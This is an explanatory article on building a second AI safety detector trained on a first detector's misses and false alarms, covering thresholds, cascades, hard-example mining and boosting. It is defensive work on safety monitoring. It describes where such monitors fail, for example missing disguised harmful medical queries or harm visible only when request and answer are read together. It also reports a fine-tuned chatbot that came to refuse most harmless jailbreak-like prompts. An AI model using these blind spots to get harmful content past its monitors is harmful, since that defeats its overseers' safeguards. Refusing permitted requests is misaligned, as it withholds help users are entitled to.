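# Training a second safety detector on the errors of the first

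## What a safety detector does and which errors it leaves

A safety detector is a model that reads the text going into or coming out of an AI system, scores it for harm, and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Companies that run large language models use detectors to stop requests and answers that the model's own safety training lets through, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Detectors let some harmful content through (a miss) and flag some harmless content (a false alarm). A developer can collect these errors and use them to train a second detector to correct the first. Researchers developed this idea from 1990 onwards in learning theory and in face detection in photographs. Few published studies have tried it directly on safety detectors, so much of the evidence comes from related methods.

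An input detector reads the user's request before the model answers it, and an output detector reads the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that uses one of each. Its output detector updates its score after every token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the answer off as soon as the score crosses the threshold. This system can miss a request and an answer that each look innocent but are harmful in combination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could exploit this gap, and replaces the pair with one detector that judges the answer in light of the request. In tests that offered bounties for breaking either system, the older one had 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts and the new one had 2 in 226,000. The new system's rate is about half the older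 one's, though two breaches are too few to estimate the ratio reliably.

The detectors in this comparison learned from synthetic examples, which a language model wrote from lists of permitted and forbidden content, and none was trained on another's errors. Still, the result suggests that a second detector that reads only answers would learn little from misses where the harm is clear only when the request and answer are read together, however many such misses its developer collects.

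### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

How a detector produces its score depends on its design. Many detectors are language models that reply with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of detectors for local linguistic contexts, gets a graded score from such a model by using the probability that the model gives to the first token of its reply. A probe, a very small model that reads the internal activations of the model it guards, produces a score directly. In both cases, the threshold turns the score into a verdict.

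Two rates describe the verdicts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the miss rate as the probability that a detector passes an item, given that the item is malicious. Its second measure is the probability that the detector passes an item given that the item is harmless, and the false-alarm rate is one minus that. So:

- miss rate = misses ÷ all harmful items
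- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless items

Lowering the detector's threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two ways to choose the threshold. The first maximises the sum of the catch rate and the harmless-pass rate, which also maximises the Youden index. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score of any harmful example in the collection, which guarantees no misses on that collection but not on other harmful text.

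Developers with paying users tend to set a limit on false alarms first and then catch what they can within it. Sharma and colleagues searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training or its detectors) while raising the false alarm rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use. An early prototype, which they had tuned for robustness without such a limit, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

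A detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate both depend on the kind of content it checks, so a detector that does well on one kind can do badly on another. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's detector Llama Guard 3 8B missed 15% of a curated set of violations, with a 9% false-alarm rate. On a benchmark of injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads while working, it missed 46%, with a 10% false-alarm rate. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, with hardly any false alarms. The paper's explanation is that the service's training data probably did not cover heavily disguised medical harm. A second detector is worth considering only because misses are uneven in this way, since random misses would have no pattern for it to learn.

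Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on prevalence, the share of traffic that is harmful. As harm gets rarer, precision falls even if the detector stays the same. *StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of misbehaving agents, works this out for a detector that catches 95.4% of bad cases with a 5.6% false-alarm rate. When 8.1% of cases are bad, about 60% of its flags are correct. If one case in a thousand were bad, the same two rates would give a precision of about 1.7%.

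### A million exchanges

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 900 exchanges correctly, and its residual errors are 100 misses and 9,990 false alarms. The 989,110 exchanges it did not flag are the passed traffic. About 1 in 9,900 of these is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all exchanges.

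In this example, a second detector reads the traffic the first one passed. It catches half of the 100 harmful exchanges the first one missed and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | First detector | Second detector, on passed traffic | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges it reads | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Missed | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 989 | 10,979 |
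| Precision of its flags | 8.3% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| Harm in what still passes | 1 in 9,891 | 1 in 19,761 | 1 in 19,761 |

The second detector halves the remaining harm, but more than 95% of its flags are wrong. The first detector has already removed most of the harmful content, so what remains is about ten times rarer in the second detector's input. With the first detector's 1% false-alarm rate, the second would raise about 9,890 false alarms for the same 50 catches, a precision of half a percent. To be usable at all, it has to be far stricter than the first detector while still catching harmful content that the first failed to recognise.

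Whether about 20 false alarms per catch is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If it sends the exchange to a human reviewer, 989 extra reviews per million exchanges may be acceptable. If it causes the system to refuse the user, the standard is stricter. The latest system from Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic in total, while the second detector's false alarms alone would be about 0.1%.

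The developer could also run the second detector on the 10,890 exchanges that the first one flagged, to clear false alarms. Which errors it can repair depends on the combination rule, which sets whether one flag is enough to block an exchange or both detectors must agree.

### Lower the threshold, retrain, or add a detector

One cheaper option for a developer facing those 100 misses is to lower the first detector's threshold. This requires no training or second model, so it is the baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat. In the example, the two detectors together catch 95% of harm at a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. If the first detector alone could catch 95% at a lower false-alarm rate, the second would be a waste of money.

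*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compared an input detector alone with a policy that also reviewed selected answers, matching the two on how many harmless prompts they refused. The review stage gave a small benefit on the evaluation set and no consistent benefit on held-out data. The paper suggests that carefully tuning the detector alone may be preferable where simplicity or low compute use matters. The study tuned the settings of the two stages jointly and did not fit a model to the input stage's misses. Its results are a reason not to add a second stage by default, but they don't show how a stage built around the first one's errors would perform.

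Retraining the first detector with its errors added to the training data keeps the system to one model. But any verdict may change, including correct ones, so the developer has to test everything again. A second detector doesn't change the first one's verdicts, and it can differ from the first in size, design or input. But it uses computing time on every exchange it handles and adds its own false alarms.

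### Where the methods come from

Boosting means training models in sequence, each weighted towards the errors of those before it, and adding up their scores. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learning method that does only slightly better than guessing could be turned into one that is almost always right. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) proved that it could and gave a procedure. The procedure trains a first model on ordinary examples, a second on a mixture in which the first is right exactly half the time, and so no better than guessing, and a third on cases where the first two disagree. Taking a majority vote of the three cuts an error of 10% to at most 2.8%. The proof assumes that the learning method can still beat guessing on every such mixture, however hard, and that correctly labelled examples are readily available. Neither assumption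 is safe for content that a safety detector has missed. AdaBoost, which Schapire later developed with Yoav Freund, weights examples instead of filtering them and became the standard version of boosting.

A cascade runs detectors in order, and each later one examines only what the one before it passes on. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) made the design well known by using it to find faces in photographs. A fuller account, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), describes a cascade of 38 stages. The first stage checks two simple features of each image patch, rejects about half of the patches without faces and keeps nearly all the faces. Viola and Jones trained each later stage on faces plus the false alarms of the stages before it, so the later stages learned from earlier errors, but only from false alarms. They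 also compared a cascade of ten small stages with one large model trained on all the same examples. Accuracy was about equal, but the cascade was almost ten times faster.

In most safety cascades, the second detector reads only what the first sends on. In the latest system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger detector. Both learned from the same kind of data, and neither learned from the other's errors. The larger detector can withdraw a false alarm, but it never receives a harmful exchange that the probe does not send on. To recover misses, a second detector has to read the traffic that the first one cleared. In the example of 1,000,000 exchanges, that means reading 989,110 instead of 10,890, about ninety times as many.

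Hard-negative mining searches a large pool for examples that the current model gets wrong and adds them to its training data. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace the method to Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, when it was called bootstrapping. In object detection, there can be 100,000 background patches for every object, far too many to train on, and most are easy to classify. To train a face detector, the developer therefore starts with all the faces and a small random set of background patches, trains the model, runs it on more images, adds its false alarms to the background set, and trains it again. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, used the same loop to avoid choosing non-face examples by hand. In its basic form,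 the method retrains one model on its own errors. For support vector machines, a form of it provably reaches the best solution for the whole dataset. For other models, as Shrivastava and colleagues note, developers usually run the loop once and have no such proof.

### Hard negatives and hard positives

Hard negatives are harmless examples that the detector scores as harmful (false alarms), and hard positives are harmful examples that it scores as harmless (misses). "Negative" and "positive" here refer to the true label. This can be confusing because statisticians call a miss a "false negative", where "negative" refers to the detector's verdict. In the example, the 9,990 false alarms are the hard negatives and the 100 misses are the hard positives.

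The literature often uses "hard-negative mining" and "hard example mining" interchangeably. Shrivastava and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose "hard example mining" because their method draws on every class, not only negatives. But *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) lists that method in its history of hard-negative mining, and *Representation Learning from Limited Educational Data with Crowdsourced Labels* (2020) treats the two names as one technique. When a paper reports that hard-negative mining improved a safety detector, it is worth checking which errors went into the training data, because training on harmless examples mainly makes a detector flag less.

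False alarms are easier to collect than misses. Viola and Jones scanned 9,500 images that contained no faces, so every detection was a false alarm and nobody had to label it. A developer can do nearly the same by running a safety detector on conversations that are almost certainly harmless. Misses are harder to find because they are unlabeled and mixed in with everything else the detector passed. In the example, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen passed exchanges would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding a miss.

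## How the first detector's errors are found

Reviewing the traffic a detector flags reveals its false alarms, but its misses are in the traffic it let through, which nobody reads by default. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the same problem on online platforms. An auditor can estimate precision by labelling a random sample of flagged items, but estimating how much harm the system missed means searching through everything it left up.

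In the example of a million exchanges, more than nine in ten flagged exchanges are false alarms, so those errors are easy to find, but a reviewer of the passed traffic has to read about 9,900 exchanges to find each miss. At one minute per exchange, that takes 165 hours, or about four working weeks. Finding fifty misses, a small training set, would take one person about four years.

Measuring the miss rate by random review also takes many reads. Estimating a rare share p to within a relative error ε, with 95% confidence, takes about (1.96/ε)² ÷ p random reads. If 1 in 9,900 reads turns up a miss, estimating the miss rate to within 20% of its true value takes about 950,000 reads, which would find about 96 misses.

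Complaints also reveal false alarms, especially where users can appeal. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that Google resolves 99% of advertisers' appeals within 24 hours. Advertisers have a strong reason to appeal, because a suspension stops their campaigns. A chatbot user who gets an unnecessary refusal may just rephrase the question instead of complaining.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of their flags were false alarms, depending on the detector and dataset. Correct flags and false alarms often had similar scores, so no cutoff separated them. The researchers trained a second model to put likely false alarms at the front of the review queue. Its only examples of safe behaviour were records that the detector had passed, which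 differ from the safe records that a detector flags. A model that learns from them directly may reproduce the detector's decisions instead of correcting them. The method therefore shifts the safe examples towards the flagged ones before training. When reviewers had time for only 5% of the flags, it found a third more false alarms than the strongest earlier method. This is close to training a second model on the first one's errors, but the second model only orders the queue and doesn't withdraw any flags.

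Harmful examples that the first detector catches are easy to collect, but they may have little in common with the ones it misses.

### Sources of misses and their biases

A random audit finds each kind of miss in proportion to how often it occurs, so it is the standard for judging other sources. Every source that takes less effort finds some kinds of miss more readily than others.

Reviewers can save time by reading a larger share of high-scoring exchanges than of the rest. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of passed traffic, 9,891 exchanges, contains 60 of the 100 misses. A reviewer who reads 5,000 of these exchanges and 5,000 of the rest should find about 30 misses in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Reading 10,000 exchanges at random should find about one.

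To estimate the total number of misses from such a sample, the reviewer gives each miss an importance weight of one divided by its chance of selection. A miss from the top group then counts as about 2, and a miss from the rest as about 196. The estimate is correct on average as long as every exchange has some chance of selection. Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes a system of this kind that has run daily for over a year. It samples risky and widely viewed content more heavily, and a language model labels the sample. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) estimates the share of violations from a small labelled subset and the scores of all items, which gives a total but does not show which items are the misses.

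Importance weights correct the estimate, but they can't supply training examples that the reviewer never found. In the example, the lower-scoring group contains 40% of the misses, yet about four in five samples would include none of that group's misses. A second detector trained on one of those samples would have no examples of them.

A slower and stronger model can later read the traffic that the first detector passed, when no user is waiting for an answer. The main obstacle is cost. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) reduced the cost by filtering the ads, removing duplicates and grouping similar ads. A language model then reviewed one ad from each group, and the system applied its verdict to the whole group. This cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold and found twice as much violating content as an earlier model.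 Conversations probably vary more than ads, so grouping them may save less.

Suppose the stronger model flags 70 of the 100 misses and 0.1% of the harmless exchanges. A human reviewer would then read 1,059 exchanges to confirm 70 misses, or about 15 per miss instead of 9,900. The stronger model labels the other 30 misses harmless. If the developer trains the second detector on these labels, it will learn to pass similar content, and if the developer uses only the confirmed misses, those 30 will be absent from its training data.

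The same 30 are also missing from any test that uses the stronger model's labels. The first detector would appear to catch 900 of 970 harmful exchanges, or 93%, when it really catches 90%. If the second detector caught 35 of the 70 known misses and none of the other 30, it would appear to catch half of the first detector's misses instead of 35%.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* compared low-compute input detectors for Anthropic's models and combined some of them in two stages. All the detectors were trained on the same synthetic data, and none on another's errors. About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system on the developer's behalf. The study included these prompts only if an output detector had judged the model's answer harmful. This set therefore leaves out prompts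 that drew harmful answers the output detector missed, so the results don't measure how well the new detectors would catch them.

Human labels can show how reliable the labelling model is. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), experts build a small set of trusted labels, and the company measures other labellers, both people and language models, against it. This works for the kinds of content the experts include, but the set will not cover a kind of harm they haven't thought of.

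User reports are biased because people tend to report content they didn't want to see. Someone who asks a chatbot for harmful instructions and receives them has little reason to report the answer. Reports are therefore likely to contain more abuse and bad advice than deliberate misuse, which is what a detector for weapons instructions is meant to stop.

Red-teamers look for deliberate misuse, but what they find depends on their instructions, skills and incentives. They may also find very little. The bounty tests of Anthropic's two systems produced only 15 serious breaches in total. An attack that one system misses may also be caught by another. The red-teamers whose prompts Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reused had attacked other models and had no access to the new detectors. The researchers warn that the new detectors could do worse against people attacking them directly.

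Once a developer has found one miss, similar ones are easier to find. The developer can search the traffic that the first detector passed for exchanges that resemble the miss, or use jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model writes variants of a known jailbreak. Both methods can turn one example into hundreds, but most of the new examples are of a kind already found.

### The mining loop

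Adapted to a safety detector, the loop of hard-negative mining has five steps:

1. Train the detector on labelled harmful and harmless examples.
2. Run it on a large pool of examples that it did not train on. A detector usually makes fewer errors on its own training data than on new text.
3. Compare its verdicts with the correct labels and keep the confident errors, meaning the harmless examples with the highest scores and the harmful examples with the lowest.
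4. Remove near-duplicates, so that one widely copied prompt doesn't dominate the collection.
5. Add the errors to the training data, train the detector again and return to step 2.

To build a second detector, the developer stops after step 4, leaves the first detector unchanged and trains a new model on the collected errors. The training set also needs ordinary examples that the first detector got right, because among the errors, everything it flagged is harmless and everything it passed is harmful. A model could score perfectly on the errors alone by reversing the first detector's outputs, but it would be useless on normal traffic.

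Sung and Poggio's original version, bootstrapping, alternated between training a model and scanning images for its errors. This is slow for large neural networks, which learn from small batches over many thousands of steps. Shrivastava and colleagues' online hard example mining selects errors within each training step. The network scores every candidate region in the current images, and a filter removes regions that largely overlap. The network then learns only from the remaining regions with the highest loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. A confident error has a high loss, so this selects the same kind of example as step 3 without a separate scan.

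Computer vision researchers still use simple forms of the method. *MITE-Net* (2026), a system for finding tiny objects in video, trains on three background regions for every object, choosing the regions with the highest scores. Like bootstrapping and online hard example mining, it improves a single model using its own errors.

Text often lacks the ready-made labels that Viola and Jones got from photographs without faces. The conversations that a detector scores highest in an unlabelled pool are also the most likely to be harmful, so treating them all as false alarms would add mislabelled examples to the training data. Document search has a similar problem, because some passages that look like hard negatives are relevant. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, describes a remedy in which a slower, more accurate model rescores the mined passages and removes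 the doubtful ones. Using this remedy for a safety detector would bring back the bias of the stronger model's labels.

Step 3 assumes that hard examples teach a model more than random ones. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this on chatbots rather than detectors. They had Meta's Llama 3 8B answer each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times. Three detectors voted on whether each answer was harmful, and a prompt's hardness was the share of its answers that were harmful. For 2,388 prompts, some but not all of the answers were harmful. They retrained the model on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers. They also mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

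| Llama 3 8B | Successful attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Random half, with harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Hardest half, with harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Hardest half, without harmless lookalikes | 2.1% | 83.8% |

Training on the hardest half stopped more attacks than training on a random half, but it also made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general shift towards refusing, which a developer could get by lowering the detector's threshold. The last row suggests that a detector trained on misses alone may learn to flag everything that resembles a miss, so the training data should also include harmless examples that look similar.

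The labels in this experiment also depended on existing detectors. According to a majority vote of three detectors, the model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts, and the researchers left these prompts out of training. This group would include any prompt whose harmful answers were missed by at least two of the detectors. Voting reduces the effect of errors that only one detector makes, but it doesn't help with errors that most of them share.

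### Training a generator to find errors

A developer with too few real misses can generate new examples with a language model and keep those the detector gets wrong. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also trains the generator to produce such errors. Its detector, DuoGuard, has 0.5 billion parameters and covers English, French, German and Spanish. The method retrains DuoGuard on its own errors rather than adding a second detector.

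The process starts with about 2.06 million labelled texts from public datasets, 81% of them in English. For each text, the generator writes eight new versions in a chosen language, each of which should keep the original label. A copy of the generator that has had no extra training rates each version for harm from 1 to 5. A filter removes versions whose ratings don't fit their labels, along with refusals and texts whose length differs too much from the original. The current detector then scores the rest. Its errors, both misses and false alarms, go into the training data, and the researchers train a new detector from scratch. They also train the generator to prefer versions the detector got wrong over those it got right. One round takes about 74 hours on hardware similar to Nvidia's H100 chips, including 48 hours to write the examples.

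The theory behind the method treats training as a game between the two models. The generator tries to raise the following quantity and the detector tries to lower it:

average of −log p(correct label | generated text) − β × (distance of the generator from its starting point)

The first term is large when the detector gives the correct label a low probability, so the generator gains most from the detector's confident errors. The second term penalises the generator for moving away from the text it originally tended to write, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Deng and colleagues prove that, if β is large enough, the two models converge to an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing alone. In the experiments, β was 0.01. Even at equilibrium, the result covers text that the generator is likely to write, which may differ from what real users and attackers write.

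DuoGuard's average F1 score (which combines precision and catch rate) on six English benchmarks was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for Llama Guard 3 8B, a much larger model. DuoGuard scored lower than Llama Guard on two benchmarks, OpenAI's moderation data (70.8 against 79.0) and XSTest (82.3 against 88.4). It scored much higher on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, but its starting data included the training portions of both. Although Deng and colleagues removed overlapping test items, a detector still has an advantage on new examples from a source it trained on.

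The comparison with Llama Guard therefore can't show how much the error mining contributed. The improvement from one round to the next is a better test. The first round brought large gains in the three languages other than English, especially Spanish and German. But only 13% of the examples generated in that round were in English, so the detector also got much more text in the languages where it had been weak. The paper's ablations, which test parts of the method separately, don't compare training on the detector's errors with training on an equal number of randomly chosen generated examples. Without that comparison, the gains could come from the extra text in those languages, from the selection of errors or from both.

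The harm ratings limit what the generator can find. If the rating model fails to recognise a harmful text, the filter discards the text before the detector scores it. The generator can therefore expose harm that the detector misses only if the rating model recognises it.

### Why sampling near the threshold is not enough

Many methods for choosing examples select those the model is uncertain about instead of those it gets wrong. In uncertainty sampling, a developer asks people to label the examples whose scores are closest to the threshold, because their classification could easily change. This often makes good use of a small labelling budget. *MrGuard* (2025) mentions a related approach in the safety detector GuardReasoner, which has a training stage focused on difficult examples. Both approaches improve one model instead of training a second.

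*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Google Research, 2025) describes a version of this idea used to detect unsafe ads. A language model first labels a large pool of ads, and the method groups similar ones. It then looks for overlaps between groups with opposite labels, and experts label examples from those overlaps. The developers retrain the model on the expert labels and repeat the process. Five or six rounds used roughly 250 to 450 expert labels, and Google reports reducing training data by a factor of up to 10,000 while keeping or improving the model's quality.

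This method finds confusion only if the model gives opposite labels to similar ads, so the model's most consistent misses are the hardest to find. If the model labels every ad of a certain harmful kind as safe, there is no overlap around that kind, and the experts may never see an example.

Sampling by score has the same weakness. In the example of a million exchanges, a reviewer who read the top-scoring 1% of passed traffic would find 60 misses, about one in every 165 exchanges read. The other 40 misses have lower scores, so repeating the process would never find them. Low-scoring misses are likely when the training data didn't cover a type of content, which was the suggested explanation for the disguised medical queries that OpenAI's moderation service passed. False alarms can also be confident, as some are in PIDS-Bench, a benchmark for detectors.

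The 60 misses near the threshold are also the weakest reason to build a second detector, because a lower threshold would catch all of them, though with 9,831 more false alarms. To improve on that, a second detector would have to catch them with fewer false alarms. The strongest reason to build one is the misses with very low scores, which no reasonable threshold would catch because most harmless traffic has low scores too. Sampling near the threshold leaves those misses out of the second detector's training data.

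To find the first detector's errors, a developer needs information other than that detector's score. One option is to start with exchanges that the first detector scored low and a stronger model scored high, since at least one of the two must be badly wrong. Reports and red-teaming can supply others. To find misses that don't appear in any of these sources, the developer still has to read some low-scoring traffic at random. In the example, a developer who read 10,000 of these exchanges would expect to find fewer than one miss, but a single miss of a new kind would let the developer search for similar ones.

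## How boosting turns errors into a training signal

Boosting is one way to train a second detector on the first detector's errors. It keeps the correctly judged examples in the training data alongside the errors and changes how much each example counts.

AdaBoost combines yes-or-no classifications by weighted vote, while gradient boosting adds scores together and trains each new model to correct the errors left in the earlier models' combined score. Gradient boosting suits a pair of detectors better, because weighted voting needs at least three models to improve on a single model.

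### AdaBoost's weight update

AdaBoost gives every labelled example a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After training a model, it updates them in three steps:

1. Add up the weights of the examples the model got wrong. This is the weighted error, ε.
2. Give the model a vote weight, α = ½ ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε), which is larger for more accurate models.
3. Multiply the weight of each wrongly judged example by e^α and of each correctly judged one by e^−α, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

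The next model trains on the new weights. In the final system, each model votes +1 for harmful or −1 for harmless. AdaBoost multiplies each vote by the model's vote weight, and the system flags the example if the sum of the weighted votes is above zero.

Suppose ten examples each have a weight of 0.10, and the first detector gets three wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote weight is ½ ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.42. The update raises the weight of each error to 0.153 and lowers the others to 0.065. After rescaling, the three errors have a weight of 0.167 each and the other seven examples have 0.071 each.

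The three errors now carry half of the total weight, and the same would happen whatever the first detector's error rate was. The first detector is therefore no better than chance on the new weights. A second detector that copied all its verdicts, or reversed them all, would have a weighted error of 0.5 and a vote weight of zero. To get a nonzero vote weight, the second detector has to use evidence that the first one ignored or used badly.

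### Why two votes are not enough

Suppose the second detector gets all three of those errors right but makes three new mistakes among the other seven examples. Its weighted error is 3 × 0.071, or 0.214, and its vote weight is 0.65.

Adding the two votes gives no improvement over the second detector alone. When the detectors agree, the pair gives their shared verdict, and when they disagree, the second detector's vote determines the result because it has the larger weight. The pair therefore makes the same three mistakes as the second detector. Other weights would only change which detector determines the result when they disagree. The developer could instead flag an example if either detector flags it, but this would catch more harm only by including the false alarms of both.

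A third detector can break the deadlock. The table shows how the weight of each example changes before the third detector trains.

| Examples | At the start | After the first detector | After the second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that the first gets wrong | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 |
| Three that the second gets wrong | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 |
| The other four | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 |

Suppose the third detector makes its three mistakes among the other four examples. Its weighted error is 0.136 and its vote weight is 0.92. Any two detectors can outvote the third, since the two smallest vote weights add up to 1.07. At most one detector is wrong on each example, so the combined vote is right on all ten, although each detector alone is wrong on 30% of them. Real detectors would do worse because some of their mistakes would overlap.

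AdaBoost guarantees that the share of training examples the final vote gets wrong is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all the models, where ε is each model's weighted error rate. Here the limit is 0.92 × 0.82 × 0.69, or 0.52, which is loose because the actual share is zero. Each added model that beats chance by a fixed margin lowers the limit, but the limit doesn't cover misses that nobody has found and labelled.

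### Schapire's three models

Schapire's 1990 scheme also needs three models. If the learning method can reach an error of at most b on each of the three training mixtures, the majority vote has an error of at most 3b² − 2b³ on new examples from the same source. For b = 0.1, this limit is 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, the 2.8% given earlier.

Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 examples wrong. The second model trains on a mixture in which half the examples are ones the first model got wrong and half are ones it got right. If the second model gets 10% of each half wrong, then among the original 1,000 it fails on 10 of the 100 that the first model got wrong and 90 of the 900 that the first model got right. Both models are therefore wrong on 10 examples, and they disagree on 180. The third model trains on such disagreements and gets 10% of them wrong, or 18. The majority vote is wrong on 10 + 18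 = 28 of the 1,000 examples.

The result is the same for any amount of overlap between the first two models' errors. Let m be the share of examples that both get wrong, and r the share that only the second gets wrong. Since the first model's errors make up half of the second mixture:

½ × m/b + ½ × r/(1 − b) = b, so r = (1 − b)(2b − m/b)

The two models disagree on a share r + b − m of all examples, and the third is wrong on a share b of those. The total error is:

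m + b(r + b − m) = 3b² − 2b³

The overlap m cancels out. If three models made their errors independently, a majority vote would have exactly this error rate. Schapire's mixtures achieve the same rate without assuming independence. This matters because detectors trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Schapire credits Michael Kearns with a convincing argument against the simpler plan of running one learning method many times and taking a majority vote.

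The gain depends heavily on b. An error of 30% falls to 21.6%, but an error of 45% falls only to 42.5%. Treating the three models as one and repeating the procedure brings an initial error of 10% down to about 0.23% with nine models.

Building the mixtures takes labelled examples. To choose each example for the second model, Schapire's procedure flips a coin. On heads, it draws labelled examples until it finds one the first model got right, and on tails until it finds one the first model got wrong. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the procedure needs about 99 draws to find an error, and that error is nearly always a false alarm. Examples for the third model are easier to find, because the developer can run the first two models on unlabelled traffic and label only the cases where they disagree.

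The assumption about the learning method is harder to meet. Schapire points out that, by his theorem, if no efficient method can learn a class of concepts to 99.9% accuracy, then there is some mixture of examples on which no efficient method does even slightly better than guessing. Boosting moves towards hard mixtures by design, so a developer may reach one where the second detector can't learn anything useful.

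### Fitting the second score to the first one's residual

Most detectors produce a score, which contains more information than a verdict. Gradient boosting uses the score by leaving the first detector unchanged and training a second model to predict a correction, which is added to the first detector's score.

Let p₁ be the first detector's estimated probability of harm. The method works with its log-odds, s₁ = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)), because any number can be added to log-odds and the result still converts to a probability between 0 and 1. The second detector produces a correction f, and the combined probability is p = σ(s₁ + f), where σ converts log-odds back to a probability. With y = 1 for harmful examples and y = 0 for harmless ones, training chooses f to minimise the log loss of the sum:

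loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The first detector is frozen, so only f can change. The derivative of this loss with respect to f is p − y. Training moves against the derivative, so each example's correction moves in the direction y − p, the residual. Before the second detector has learned anything, p is the first detector's probability.

| Exchange | Label y | First detector's probability | Pull, y − p |
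|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 1 | 0.02 | +0.98 |
| Harmful, caught | 1 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| False alarm | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| Harmless, passed | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

A missed harmful exchange with a score of 0.02 contributes a training signal of +0.98, close to the maximum, while a harmless exchange with the same score contributes only −0.02. But harmless exchanges are far more common, and 49 of them cancel the miss. If the second detector can't distinguish the miss from those 49 exchanges, it learns no correction. None is needed, because 0.02 is the correct score for a group in which one exchange in 50 is harmful.

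The second detector can help if it recognises a kind of exchange that the first one scores wrongly on average. Suppose 1,000 exchanges of one kind all score 0.02, but 300 of them are harmful instead of the expected 20. The harmful exchanges push the score up with a total error of 294, while the harmless ones push it down with a total error of 14. Training therefore adds about 3.0 to the log-odds for these exchanges, which raises their combined probability from 0.02 to 0.30. Whether the system then flags them depends on its threshold.

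Gradient boosting with log loss also limits how much any one example can influence training. In AdaBoost, an example's weight grows exponentially with the size of the mistake. If the models' total vote corresponds to a probability of 0.02 for a harmful example, its weight before rescaling is 7 times that of an example at 0.5. At 0.0001, it is 100 times as large. With log loss, an example's gradient never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so wrong labels do less damage, although they remain a weakness of boosting in general.

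The method assumes that the first score is a reasonable estimate of probability, but many detectors are overconfident or were trained on data with far more harm than real traffic. The developer should therefore first rescale the score, by fitting a slope and an intercept to labelled traffic, and then freeze it. Otherwise, part of the second detector's training will go toward correcting the scale, and the developer could get some of the apparent improvement by just moving the first detector's threshold.

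### When nothing predicts the residual

A correction helps only if something the second detector can observe predicts y − p. Adding a small amount of a correction c reduces the loss at a rate equal to the average of c × (y − p). If that average is zero for every correction the second detector could learn, no amount of any of them reduces the loss, because log loss is convex and a large step can't lower it when the initial rate of reduction is zero.

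Michael Kim, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou turned this condition into a test in 2019 and named it multiaccuracy. A predictor is multiaccurate for a set of functions if the average of c × (p − y) is close to zero for every function c in the set. If c marks the members of a group, the predicted and actual rates match within that group. An auditor tests the condition by training a simple model on a fairly small set of labelled examples to predict the residual. If the model succeeds, their algorithm uses it to correct the predictor and audits again. The algorithm needs only the predictor's outputs, so it could work on a detector the developer can't retrain. Kim and colleagues designed it to make predictions fairer to minority groups and tested it on tasks such as image classification, not on safety detectors.

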